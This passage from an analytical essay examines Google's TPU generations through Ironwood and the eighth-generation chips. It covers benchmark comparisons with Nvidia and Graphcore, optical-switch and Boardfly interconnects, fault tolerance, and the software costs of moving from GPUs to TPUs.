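The networks also adapted to the chips. In 2022 Google was using an automated search to redesign its models for TPU v4. One recommendation model had left the SparseCores idle about a quarter of the time. The search moved work between the model's layers until the two kinds of core were evenly loaded, which made it more than 10% faster. Researchers everywhere have the same incentive to fit their networks to the hardware, since a network that multiplies big matrices trains quickly on the machines they already have. The Transformer was such a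 network, and it ran well on GPUs too. So the TPU survived partly because of foresight and partly because nearly everyone was designing networks for machines that multiply matrices. A newcomer whose chip suits a very different kind of network can't count on anyone to invent that network.

### How much the chips improved

The 2026 review puts the growth in pod performance from TPU v2 to Ironwood at 3,600-fold. The two ends of that comparison use different arithmetic, because Ironwood was the first TPU with native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers and runs them twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In trillions of operations a second:

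- TPU v2 pod, 16 bits: 256 × 46 = 11,776
- Ironwood pod, 8 bits: 9,216 × 4,614 ≈ 42.5 million, or about 3,600 times as fast
- Ironwood pod, 16 bits: 9,216 × 2,307 ≈ 21.3 million, or about 1,800 times as fast

The larger figure is fair for developers who can train in 8 bits without making the model worse. The smaller one applies to those who still need 16 bits, and their gain in performance per watt is about 15-fold instead of about 29-fold.

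Most of the growth came from larger machines that draw more power, so only the gain per watt is evidence against Fuchs and Wentzlaff's "accelerator wall". TPU v4 did 2.7 times as much work per watt as TPU v3. Jouppi and colleagues at Google estimated that about 40% of that gain came from the move from a 16-nanometer to a 7-nanometer process and the rest from design. If the shares combine multiplicatively, manufacturing contributed a factor of about 1.5 and design about 1.8. That design gain, in a third generation of training chips, is larger than a strict reading of the wall would allow.

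Some of these gains can't recur. TPU v4's engineers shut off idle circuits and evened out the steps of the pipeline, which a company can do thoroughly only once. Ironwood doubled its peak performance by halving the length of its numbers. The eighth generation halved them again, to 4 bits, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. I think the evidence supports a slower version of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument, in which design still helps but the best opportunities get used up.

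### TPU v4 against the A100 and Graphcore

In 2023 Google compared TPU v4 with the A100. Both chips entered service in 2020 and used 7-nanometer processes. Google relied on results from MLPerf, a set of public tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLPerf's training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given network to a set quality.

The A100 had a 13% higher peak speed, but in systems of about 4,000 chips each, TPU v4 trained a language network (BERT) 1.15 times as fast and an image network (ResNet) 1.67 times as fast. In 64-chip systems, the A100 drew 1.9 times as much power on BERT and 1.3 times as much on ResNet. Combining these figures gives TPU v4 a little over twice the work per watt on both tests.

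One reason is that the A100 rarely reached its peak speed. Its power limit held its clock to an average of 1,280 MHz on BERT, against a maximum of 1,410 MHz, which alone removed most of its advantage in peak speed. The A100's arrays were also only four cells wide, so they used each input four times per fetch, compared with 128 times for the TPU's arrays. Google's engineers could not say how much each difference mattered.

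Google left the A100's successor, the H100, out of its comparison because the big cloud companies did not yet offer it when the engineers did their research. The comparison is sound for chips of the same age, but a customer choosing in 2023 could expect to have the H100 before long.

The same paper compared TPU v4 with a chip from Graphcore, a British start-up. Graphcore had put 900 megabytes of memory on the chip, left out HBM and divided the chip into 1,472 small processors. Its peak speed was within 10% of the TPU's, but in systems of 256 chips TPU v4 was more than four times as fast on both BERT and ResNet. The test doesn't show how much of the gap came from the missing HBM and how much from the difficulty of writing software for so many processors. It does show that peak speed is a poor guide for buyers of a chip with an unfamiliar design.

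### Ironwood against current Nvidia chips

For a while Google submitted few benchmark results that outsiders could compare. In a 2025 round of MLPerf training tests it entered only Trillium, and only in image generation (IEEE Spectrum, *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*). It did not enter Ironwood in the April 2026 inference round (taekim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*). Companies choose their own tests and system sizes, so even published results can be hard to compare. In that April round, Nvidia entered systems of up to 288 GPUs, while AMD compared eight-GPU machines (The Decoder, *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*).

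Google came back for the training round of November 2026, with 10 results across Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs (Google (2026) announced them on November 16). One new test covers reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. According to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), 640 Ironwood chips finished it in 18.02 minutes. NVIDIA (2026) reported 10.44 minutes for 1,024 GPUs of its newest generation, Vera Rubin. Multiplying chips by minutes gives a rough measure of the work each system needed:

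- Ironwood: 640 × 18.02 ≈ 11,500 chip-minutes
- Vera Rubin: 1,024 × 10.44 ≈ 10,700 chip-minutes

That is a difference of only 8%, against a newer chip. The comparison probably favors Ironwood, because Nvidia used more chips and adding chips usually brings diminishing returns. It also leaves out price and power.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as its predecessor, GB300, across the seven tests. The gain was largest on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, which 1,024 GPUs trained to the target in 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03. Nvidia was the only chipmaker with results in all seven tests.

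The best outside evidence on Ironwood's inference performance comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Its *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported that Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 when the chips ran an open language model with 397 billion weights in 8-bit numbers.

That lead comes mainly from price. 卜 reports in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%* that, with each user receiving 20 tokens a second, an Ironwood chip produced 9,364 tokens a second and a B200 produced 8,903, a gap of 5%. Ironwood's lead in tokens per dollar at that speed was 50.4%, so an hour on the B200 must have cost about 43% more in SemiAnalysis's estimates. A newcomer with an equally good chip would get the same result only if it also matched Google's costs.

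Nvidia kept the lead in several settings. Its GPUs can run 4-bit numbers natively, and Ironwood can't. The GB300 also performed about 30% better per dollar in part of the range when one group of chips read prompts and another wrote answers, but SemiAnalysis had not yet tested that setup on TPUs. It expects the gap to close when Google's software catches up. The test was independent but not made at arm's length, since SemiAnalysis thanked Google's engineers by name for the TPU's performance. The September test also used single exchanges. Two months later, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) noted that many TPU customers wanted results for agents, which hold long conversations over many turns.

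Nvidia also keeps improving its products. New software alone raised the GB300's output on one reasoning model by up to 2.7 times in six months, and by September 2026 Vera Rubin delivered up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in MLPerf's inference tests, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. If an entrant plans to beat today's GPU by a factor of two, a software update may erase that advantage before its chip arrives.

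### Separate chips for training and inference

In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Google (2025) described Ironwood as capable of training the largest models and optimized for serving them. A year later, Google split these jobs between two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. The table compares both with Ironwood, using figures for the new chips from Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*.

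| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity (GB) | 192 | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB a second) | 7,300 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip vector memory (MB) | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 4,614 at 8 bits | 12,600 at 4 bits | 10,100 at 4 bits |
| Batch that keeps the multipliers busy (tokens) | 316 | 483 | 294 |

The last row applies the textbook's rule again. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, and the chip performs two operations with it for every token, so a batch of B tokens needs 4B operations per byte of weights. TPU 8t can do 1,930 operations in the time it takes to load a byte, so computing takes as long as loading when B is about 483.

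The training chip loads data from memory more slowly than Ironwood did. Google could accept that because training uses large batches, which reuse each weight many times. Inference produces an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier in the conversation. A larger batch would use the multipliers better but would make each person wait longer. TPU 8i therefore has faster HBM, and three times as much on-chip memory to keep more of the cache beside the processor.

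TPU 8t keeps the SparseCores, while TPU 8i replaces its four SparseCores with a single engine for combining results between cores, which cuts the delay in that step to a fifth. TPU 8i also connects its chips in a pattern with fewer steps between distant ones.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls the split an explicit acknowledgment that training and inference need different hardware. That is right, but Google had acknowledged it before. The first TPU did only inference, the fourth generation had a "lite" version for inference, and the fifth came as the cheaper v5e and the faster v5p. The 2026 review covers five generations, all training chips, and leaves out Trillium as inference-focused. So Google's training chips kept one layout as models changed, but using one chip for both training and inference was the exception.

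Both new chips still have two TensorCores, HBM and software-controlled memory, and developers can run the same programs on either. But Google no longer tries to serve everyone with one balance of arithmetic, memory and communication. In November it added two more versions, making four new TPU systems in one year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Each extra chip brings its own design costs, which few newcomers could spread over enough sales.

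Google claims up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar for TPU 8t, and up to 80% better inference performance per dollar for TPU 8i. Google did not specify a model for the training figure in its announcement. Speed also depends on the number format. The 4-bit mode doubles the speed of the matrix units, so TPU 8t's peak at 8 bits should be about 6,300 trillion operations a second, or 1.4 times Ironwood's.

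### Experience and a clean start

An incumbent's experience is most valuable where published papers can't pass it on. Google searched for the best way to split a language model over 512 TPU v4 chips and found one that ran 2.3 times as fast as a novice's settings on the same hardware. For a different model, the search found settings that ran 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. A new chip maker's first customers are all novices on its chip, and they may judge the hardware by the slower speed they get with their own settings.

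Because the layout stays stable, Google can reuse its tuned models and compiler improvements on each new chip. Google makes the chips as well as the models and compiler, so it can begin tuning before a chip is released. Outside developers usually can't start tuning for a merchant chip until its maker releases it.

Running a large fleet also exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Some chips occasionally make arithmetic errors without warning, and these can damage a model in training. Ironwood repeats a random sample of its vector calculations when those circuits would otherwise be idle, and compares the results. Google has used this method to find defective chips that had passed every other check. An entrant with a few thousand chips will see such faults too rarely to learn much about them.

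Google's experience is harder to credit for how well TPU v4 suited large language models. Google began designing the chip two years before GPT-3 was published in 2020 and started the enthusiasm for these models. Even so, PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model, ran at 57.8% of TPU v4's peak speed over 50 days of training. The engineers had not predicted language models in particular, and they credit the chip's flexible and balanced design. A newcomer could aim for the same kind of design without ten years of practice.

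A new hardware maker has no old programs to support, so it can choose 4-bit arithmetic, a large on-chip memory or inference alone from the start. OpenAI chose inference alone for Jalapeño. This freedom is less of an advantage over Google than it seems, because Google's compiler hides most hardware changes from developers. Google removed the SparseCores in TPU 8i, tripled the on-chip memory and rearranged the links between chips, and programs written for Ironwood still ran.

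A new chip maker could take the bolder step of specializing further than Google has, and some start-ups have built chips for Transformers alone. Transformers make up 74% of Google's training work, so the market is large enough. But a chip has to earn back its cost over the years after it arrives, and the models in use can change in that time. Recurrent networks made up 29% of Google's inference in early 2020 and less than 0.5% of its training work in 2026.

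## Joining thousands of chips into one machine

A single chip can't train a large language model. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, according to the 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues. Ironwood can do 2,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at peak speed one chip would need more than four years, and a full pod of 9,216 would need about four hours. One chip also has too little memory. At two bytes each, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 fill about 1,340 gigabytes, seven times what an Ironwood chip holds, and training must store a correction for every weight too.

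### How chips share the work

Engineers can divide training among chips in three ways, and they often combine them:

- In data parallelism, every chip holds the same weights and works on different examples.
- In model parallelism, several chips each do part of the same matrix multiplication.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a few of the network's layers and sends its results to the chip with the next layers.

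The links between chips carry corrections in the first case and partial results in the other two. Suppose four chips training by data parallelism compute corrections of 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 to the same weight, each from different examples. Each chip needs the average, 0.15, before it adjusts its own copy, because the four copies of the model would drift apart if each chip applied its own correction. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens for every weight at every training step.

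All the chips therefore have to finish a step before any can start the next. "If any one chip fails, computation stops," Vahdat told reporters, according to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*.

### The torus and the 64-chip cube

Every TPU since 2017 has had its own router and direct links to neighboring chips, so a pod needs no separate chips to pass messages along. In the second and third generations, Google arranged the chips in a grid and linked the last chip in each row and column back to the first, so that each row and column forms a ring. This layout, called a torus, suits the all-reduce because each chip can add its corrections to a running total and pass that total to the next chip in the ring.

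For TPU v4, Google wanted to join 4,096 chips into one machine and changed to a three-dimensional torus, which gives each chip six links instead of four. The calculation below shows the benefit of the extra links.

| Arrangement of 4,096 chips | Steps between the two most distant chips | Links crossing the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 32 + 32 = 64 | 128 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 512 |

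With half as many links again per chip, the machine could move four times as much data from one half to the other.

Cable length was a harder problem. Some of TPU v3's wraparound connections were too long for electrical cable and needed optical links, which cost more than ten times as much. In TPU v4, Google kept the short links electrical by putting a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips in each rack, along with the 16 host computers that feed them data. Only the links leaving the cube are optical. An 8 × 8 × 8 cube would have needed several racks.

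Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing links, 96 in all. To close the rings, Google connects each pair of links on opposite faces to the same optical switch, which takes 48 switches. Each switch has 128 working ports and each cube uses two of them, so a switch can connect 64 cubes. With 64 chips per cube, that makes the 4,096-chip pod.

An optical circuit switch contains tiny mirrors that tilt to steer light from one fiber into another. An ordinary network switch turns the light into an electrical signal, reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet on. The mirrors only reflect, so the optical switch uses very little power and can handle faster links without being replaced. But each port connects to only one other port at a time.

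Google can tilt mirrors in milliseconds to divide a pod into slices, the smaller machines it assigns to particular jobs. A 256-chip job on TPU v3 had to wait for 256 adjacent idle chips, but on TPU v4 it can use any four idle cubes. Engineers can also choose a slice's shape, such as 8 × 8 × 8 for heavy traffic between all the chips or 4 × 4 × 32 for a long pipeline. Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2023 that the optical equipment made up less than 5% of the whole machine's cost.

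The switches also brought machines into use sooner. A TPU v3 pod was unusable until Google had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late delivery held up the whole machine. On TPU v4, each rack could start work as soon as its own 64 chips passed their tests. If a chip serves for six years, every month it spends waiting for other parts wastes about 1.4% of its life.

### Spare cubes

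Each host computer feeds four chips, so an Ironwood pod has 2,304 hosts, and the hosts are the main threat to its availability. Suppose that each host works 99.9% of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that all of them are working at a given moment is

0.999²³⁰⁴ ≈ 0.10

A job that needed the whole pod could run only about a tenth of the time. Fixed cabling would also limit smaller jobs. A job on 2,048 chips would depend on 512 particular hosts, which are all working at the same time only about 60% of the time.

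Google solves this by keeping some cubes spare. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips use 32 cubes each, or 128 in total, which leaves 16 spare. When a host fails, the optical switches disconnect its cube and connect a spare one, so Google can run all four jobs whenever any 128 of the 144 cubes are working. The table shows how much the spare cubes help at three levels of host reliability.

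| Each host works | Whole pod working | A fixed block of 2,048 chips working | At least 128 cubes working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 10% | 60% | over 99.99% |
| 99.5% | 0.001% | 8% | about 95% |
| 99.0% | practically never | 0.6% | about 12% |

Even with hosts available only 99.0% of the time, Google could nearly always run three of the four jobs. A newcomer with less reliable servers could use the same method with more spares. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because chips and cables also fail, and one power or cooling fault can disable many racks at once.

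Spares also cost money, and sixteen spare cubes contain 1,024 chips, or 11% of the pod. In their 2026 review, Jouppi and colleagues discuss the alternative of putting spare chips and switches in every rack, where the extra equipment could take up nearly half the space. With spare cubes, Google can change the number of spares once it knows how often parts fail.

### Goodput

A chip failure interrupts training even when a spare cube is available. Google's system drops the failed chip, assigns a spare, reloads a saved copy of the model and resumes training, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The job loses the time this takes and all the work since the last save. Goodput is the share of a machine's running time that produces useful training progress, so a machine that spends a tenth of its time recovering from faults has a goodput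 of 90%.

The usual way to save a model during training is to write its weights to storage at intervals. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, explains that this would have been too slow for a job that spread many TPU v4 chips over several data centers. Google's engineers instead kept extra copies of the model in the machines' memory and restarted from an intact copy after a failure. Goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, rose from 85% to 97% on the largest job. Over a 100-day run, that would cut the time lost from 15 days to three.

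Google joined several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in different data centers for Gemini 2.5. Goodput was 93%, lower than for the first Gemini, because the job was larger and had more parts that could fail. Vahdat gives a target of more than 97% for TPU 8t.

Google measures its own goodput, and its figures can't be verified from public benchmarks. Ironwood's MLPerf reinforcement-learning run lasted 18 minutes, too short for failures to matter much. Buyers can therefore compare how fast two machines train, but not how many days each would lose to failures in a three-month run. This hurts newcomers most, because customers will ask them for evidence that only a long run on thousands of chips can provide.

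High goodput also doesn't mean that a machine is fast, since goodput measures the time spent training, not the work done in that time. Google's engineers have tried to measure both across all their TPUs. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, found that performance depends on every layer of the system, from the hardware to the design of the model.

### Silent errors

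Some faults don't stop the machine. Among them are the silent arithmetic errors that Ironwood checks for, which come from slight manufacturing defects or aging circuits. In data parallelism, a wrong result goes into the average and then into every chip's copy of the weights. Such errors are extremely rare on any one chip, but Google expected one to affect Gemini's training every week or two.

The engineers find the faulty chip by running a suspect step again and seeing which chip disagrees. This requires the same calculation on the same numbers to give the same answer to the last digit. Google also tests idle machines for such faults and keeps replacements running and ready to take over.

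Ironwood does some of this checking in hardware. Its matrix units contain a self-test engine that Google runs at the factory, before a machine enters service, and periodically afterward. The chip also repeats vector calculations to catch intermittent faults, rerunning work from its odd-numbered lanes on the even-numbered ones so that a defect in one lane produces a mismatch. When a chip fails a check, the optical switches disconnect it from the pod, and technicians repair it later.

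According to ServeTheHome, Google's rule of thumb is that chips wear about twice as fast for every 10 to 15 degree Celsius rise in temperature. Google has liquid-cooled its training chips since 2018 and, starting with TPU 8t, also liquid-cools the optical parts.

### Virgo and Boardfly

The largest training jobs need more than one pod. Google used to connect its pods through the same network that served the rest of its data centers. For TPU 8t it built a separate network, Virgo, which has only two layers of switches and can join 134,000 chips, or 14 pods of 9,600. Gupta and Mugazambi report that Virgo can carry 47 million billion bits a second between its two halves.

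That is about 350 billion bits a second for each chip, a few percent of what the chip's links inside the pod can carry. Engineers therefore keep model parallelism, which needs heavy traffic, within a pod and use data parallelism between pods, which then only have to exchange corrections. Google says its software can extend this method to more than a million chips in one training job.

Inference sends data in a different pattern. Many large language models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token goes to only a few of the model's many sub-networks. These may be on any chip in the machine, so any chip may have to send data to any other while a person waits for the answer. In a torus, the data passes through every chip on the way. For 1,024 chips arranged as 8 × 8 × 16, the longest route is

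8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 steps

TPU 8i uses a new arrangement called Boardfly, in which a message between any two chips takes at most seven steps. Four chips share a board, and eight boards connected by copper cable form a group of 32 chips. Optical switches link each of 36 groups directly to every other. A message to another group crosses its own group, makes one jump and then crosses the destination group. The full set has 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 work at once.

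Google measured delays up to 50% shorter with Boardfly, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). In the article, Vahdat says the company's usual way of connecting chips had been good for bandwidth but poor for delay. Google kept the torus for TPU 8t because most training traffic is between neighboring chips.

These networks have a short track record. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed every eighth-generation system as "coming soon", although customers could already rent Ironwood.

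### New systems from old chips

The two systems that Google added in November, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, avoid most of the design cost of a new chip because they reuse the two chips from April. Google says that a chip takes several years to design, while it can put together a system for a particular use in a few months (HelenTech, *Google、第 8 世代 TPU に「TPU 8tx」と「TPU 8i Max」を追加*, 2026).

TPU 8tx is a version of the training chip, TPU 8t, that has AMD processors in its host computers and uses the Boardfly network instead of the torus. Google says the new network cuts delays by up to half compared with TPU 8t. It offers TPU 8tx to governments and regulated companies for inference on confidential data. Most systems encrypt data in storage and on the network but have to decrypt it for processing. TPU 8tx protects the data during processing by isolating it in hardware.

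TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, for AI agents that must keep a whole codebase or hours of video in context. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* that the package can do about 20,200 trillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Combining the chips saves space, but arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth both double, so the package still needs a batch of about 294 tokens to keep its multipliers busy.

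A new company with one good chip could build several products around it in the same way if it also controls the packaging, the hosts and the network. A company that sells bare chips leaves those choices to its customers.

### What an entrant can buy

A company that wants to compete in training has to offer a whole machine, but it can buy much of the network. Nvidia is the main supplier of InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers, and several companies sell equipment for Ethernet, the common standard. Cables and optical parts are also for sale.

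In 2023, Google's engineers compared TPU v4 with a hypothetical version that used InfiniBand and kept Google's own links only within groups of eight chips. That version would have needed 568 switches instead of 48. At the prices they quote, $15,000 to $18,000 each, the switches alone would have cost $8.5 million to $10 million. In a simulation, the all-reduce ran 1.8 to 2.4 times slower, but because communication takes up only part of training time, training overall might have been as little as 10% slower.

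Jouppi and colleagues meant this result as an argument for optical switches. For a newcomer it is encouraging, because skipping years of work on optics is worth losing a tenth of the speed. The simulation left out some of the work that such a network gives the host computers, so the true loss could be larger. But rivals have done well with switched networks. Nvidia links 72 GPUs in a rack with its own switches and uses an ordinary network between racks, and Amazon's Trainium3 chip relies on switches too, according to NAND Research, an analyst firm. The torus and the mirrors were Google's way of building a large machine cheaply, and a newcomer can do without them.

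The links on the chip itself are harder to add late, because designers have to decide how many a chip will have, and how fast, two or three years before anyone connects the first machine. The software that finds faults and moves jobs away from them also has to fit the particular chip. Google has published a good deal about its own software. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes the programs that repair and reroute its 4,096-chip pods. A competitor can read how those programs work, but it still needs a large machine of its own to find out how its own chips fail.

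Meta, the owner of Facebook, also has this problem. Its 2024 paper *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues) describes reliability as a fundamental challenge that grows with the size of models and clusters.

A maker of inference chips can start much smaller. The 397-billion-weight model in SemiAnalysis's tests needs about 400 gigabytes in 8-bit numbers, which would fit in the memory of two TPU 8i chips. If one chip fails, the operator loses only that copy of the model and sends its users to another. Google started this way with the first TPU and needed no pod until it began training on its own chips two years later.

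Starting small is getting harder, though. Google designed Boardfly because it expects the largest models to answer faster when hundreds of chips share the work, so a newcomer selling boxes of eight chips may have to leave those models to others. The newcomer could instead sell to a cloud company that already runs large clusters and let that company supply the network and operating staff. The customer's engineers would still have to learn how the new chip fails while running their own workload on it.

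## Software and the cost of switching chips

A customer's engineers have to get their models running on a new chip before they can learn how it fails. Most models already run on Nvidia's GPUs, and moving them takes skilled work that can cost more than a cheaper chip would save. Google had good chips for years before many outside companies would use them, and software was the main reason for the delay.

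### From Python to TPU instructions

Developers write neural networks in Python with a framework, a library that supplies the matrix operations and calculates the corrections used in training. The XLA compiler then translates the program into instructions for the TPU. For *From JAX to VLIW*, Toulme rented a sixth-generation TPU for under a dollar and traced a small program through each stage.

The program is eight lines of JAX, a Google framework. It multiplies 16 rows of 64 numbers by a matrix of weights, rescales the results, turns each row into proportions that add up to one, and multiplies by a second matrix. Every layer of a Transformer does much the same.

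1. JAX records the program as a list of about 25 basic operations.
2. XLA makes 71 passes over the list to improve it. In one pass it replaces a division by 64 with a multiplication by 0.015625, which gives the same answer faster.
3. XLA cuts the matrices into tiles of 8 rows by 128 columns to match the TPU's vector unit. This program's rows hold only 64 numbers, so half of each tile is padding.
4. XLA fuses operations that share data, so that results stay on the chip instead of going out to HBM and back. The 25 operations become five kernels, small programs that the chip runs one after another.
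5. XLA schedules the memory traffic. The chip loads the second weight matrix while it is still rescaling the first results.
6. A part of the compiler that Google keeps private turns the kernels into 250 of the TPU's long instruction words.

The XLA compiler is hard to beat on regular work. In *A Debugging Journey into XLA, TPUs, and JAX*, jeffcarp's handwritten kernel for multiplying matrices 8,192 numbers wide and replacing negative results with zero took 26.2 milliseconds, while XLA's own version took 7.9.

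Hand-written kernels still matter for two central operations in language models. One is attention, in which a Transformer scores every token against every other. A passage of 10,000 tokens needs a table of 100 million scores. At two bytes each, the scores take up 200 megabytes, more than Ironwood's 128 megabytes of on-chip memory. A good kernel computes the table in blocks, keeping running totals and discarding each block, which is a different calculation from the one the developer wrote.

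The other is the mixture of experts, which sends groups of tokens of uneven sizes to its sub-networks. Padding the groups to one size wastes multiplications. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), analysts at SemiAnalysis, report in *TPUv7* that a kernel Google's engineers wrote for these uneven groups ran three to four times as fast as their earlier ones.

Programmers write such kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX. According to MaxText's *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, a guide for users of Google's open-source training code, they must also write the training derivatives by hand and find the best block sizes by trial. The guide recommends keeping XLA's version when the gain is small, because kernels are harder to debug and maintain.

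### What CUDA gives Nvidia's customers

Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA platform to write kernels for its GPUs since 2007. Nvidia has also built CUDA libraries of finished kernels for matrix multiplication, neural-network layers and communication between GPUs. PyTorch, the most widely used framework, calls these libraries, so a developer can use an Nvidia GPU for years without writing any CUDA code.

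Customers are locked in mostly by code they didn't write. Some of it comes from researchers outside Nvidia, who published FlashAttention, a method of computing attention in blocks, for GPUs first. Toulme argues that the TPU's compiler gets closer to peak speed without hand-tuning than GPU compilers do, although a perfect hand-written kernel may run faster on a GPU. GPU customers usually don't need the better compiler, because someone has already written the kernel.

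GPUs also handle a wider range of model shapes efficiently. Attention uses several parallel "heads", each working on vectors of a fixed length. Many models use a length of 64, which suits a GPU's small multiplier arrays. Ironwood's arrays are 256 cells wide, so a length of 64 can keep at most a quarter of the cells busy during attention, and a length of 128 at most half. A laboratory designing a new model can choose 256, but a company serving someone else's model has to accept its existing length. SemiAnalysis found that models with shapes that suit TPUs poorly need new kernels just to match a GPU. The work takes weeks for models that fit.

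### TensorFlow, JAX and the trouble with PyTorch

Developers first programmed TPUs in TensorFlow, through a "bridge" that translated their programs into the XLA compiler's format. In the 2026 review, Jouppi and colleagues call XLA the one constant in the training TPUs' software and say that JAX has become the language of choice. Google could move its own developers from one framework to another, but most researchers outside the company had settled on PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released in 2017.

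PyTorch normally runs each line of a program as soon as it reaches it, a style called eager execution, so the developer can stop anywhere and inspect the values. The XLA compiler optimizes best when it has the whole program in advance. In 2020 Google tried to reconcile the two with PyTorch/XLA, which collected operations in a list and compiled them later.

Few people liked PyTorch/XLA. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), developers had to mark which sections of their code to compile, waited a long time for compilation, and had no eager mode. PyTorch/XLA was also late to support PyTorch's newer tools for spreading a model over many chips. According to Patel and colleagues, some research teams at Meta used PyTorch/XLA heavily from 2020, but it never spread through the company, and Meta's managers canceled the TPU contracts in 2023.

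Google had little of this trouble because its own teams had good internal tools that customers couldn't get. By December 2025, companies that wanted TPUs were calling the software a bottleneck, according to the Reuters report *Google Challenges Nvidia by Adjusting Its TPUs to Meta's PyTorch*. The Stack reported that Lee Howes, a Google engineering lead, conceded that using TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

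### TorchTPU

Google started again in mid-2025, this time with the PyTorch team at Meta, and published TorchTPU's code on October 20, 2026. PyTorch reserves a slot for hardware that its developers don't support themselves. TorchTPU uses that slot, so PyTorch treats a TPU like any other device, and a developer can move a model to TPUs by changing "cuda" to "tpu".

TorchTPU's simplest mode sends the chip one operation at a time, which helps with finding mistakes but is slow. Another mode groups operations into larger chunks as the program runs. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raises speed by 50% to more than 100% with no work by the user. For the best speed, the developer asks PyTorch to compile the whole model, and TorchTPU passes it to XLA, Google's existing compiler. Google can also reuse most of its Pallas kernels, so the change is mainly in what the developer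 has to deal with.

By the time it released TorchTPU, Google had run the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, without altering them. TorchTPU also works with vLLM and SGLang, the two leading open-source programs for serving language models. In training tests on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, Google reached as much as 52% of peak speed on a model with 8 billion weights, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That figure is high, but the model is small and regular. The same article credits the software with a more than fourfold rise in throughput at Zenteiq.ai, an Indian AI company, though much of that gain may reflect a slow starting point.

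In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, did about a fifth as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs when running the vLLM software. Patel and colleagues objected that vLLM's TPU version was only months old, and that the testers had used a list price of $2.70 an hour that no large customer pays. Both objections are sound for a large laboratory, but a small customer would have used the same new software and might have paid close to the list price.

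Ten months later, SemiAnalysis used a preview of TorchTPU when it compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. The chip, the software and the price assumptions had all changed since the earlier test, so the whole improvement can't be credited to the software.

The public version still trailed Google's private one. In September it lacked an optimized form of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It also lacked a fully tuned way to separate prompt reading from answer writing, which Google had done for Gemini for years. A more basic complaint, which Patel and colleagues identified in 2025, was that Google had not published the TPU part of XLA or the software that runs programs on the chip, so customers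 often couldn't find out why a job was slow or failing.

### When a switch pays

A buyer gains by moving to a cheaper chip when

saving rate × yearly computing bill > cost of porting and retuning

Suppose, as an illustration, that a new chip would cut a customer's computing costs by 30% and that switching to it would cost $10 million. The customer's current computing bill must exceed about $33 million a year ($10 million ÷ 0.30) for the switch to pay for itself within a year. If the ported software stays useful for three years, a bill of about $11 million a year is enough. But customers change models often, and every new model needs some retuning. If that work costs $5 million a year, the three-year threshold rises to about $28 million.

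The saving rate depends on software. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rents Ironwood at $1.60 an hour. They assume that Nvidia's GB300 turns 30% of its peak speed into useful training work. At those figures, Ironwood costs the same per useful operation as the GB300 if it reaches 19% of its peak. If it reaches u% of its peak, the saving is 1 − 19/u. The last column applies the illustrative $10 million cost of porting the software.

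| Share of Ironwood's peak that the buyer achieves | Saving against the GB300 | Yearly bill that repays the port in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | $19 million |
| 30% | 37% | $27 million |
| 25% | 24% | $42 million |
| 20% | 5% | $200 million |
| 19% | none | no bill is large enough |

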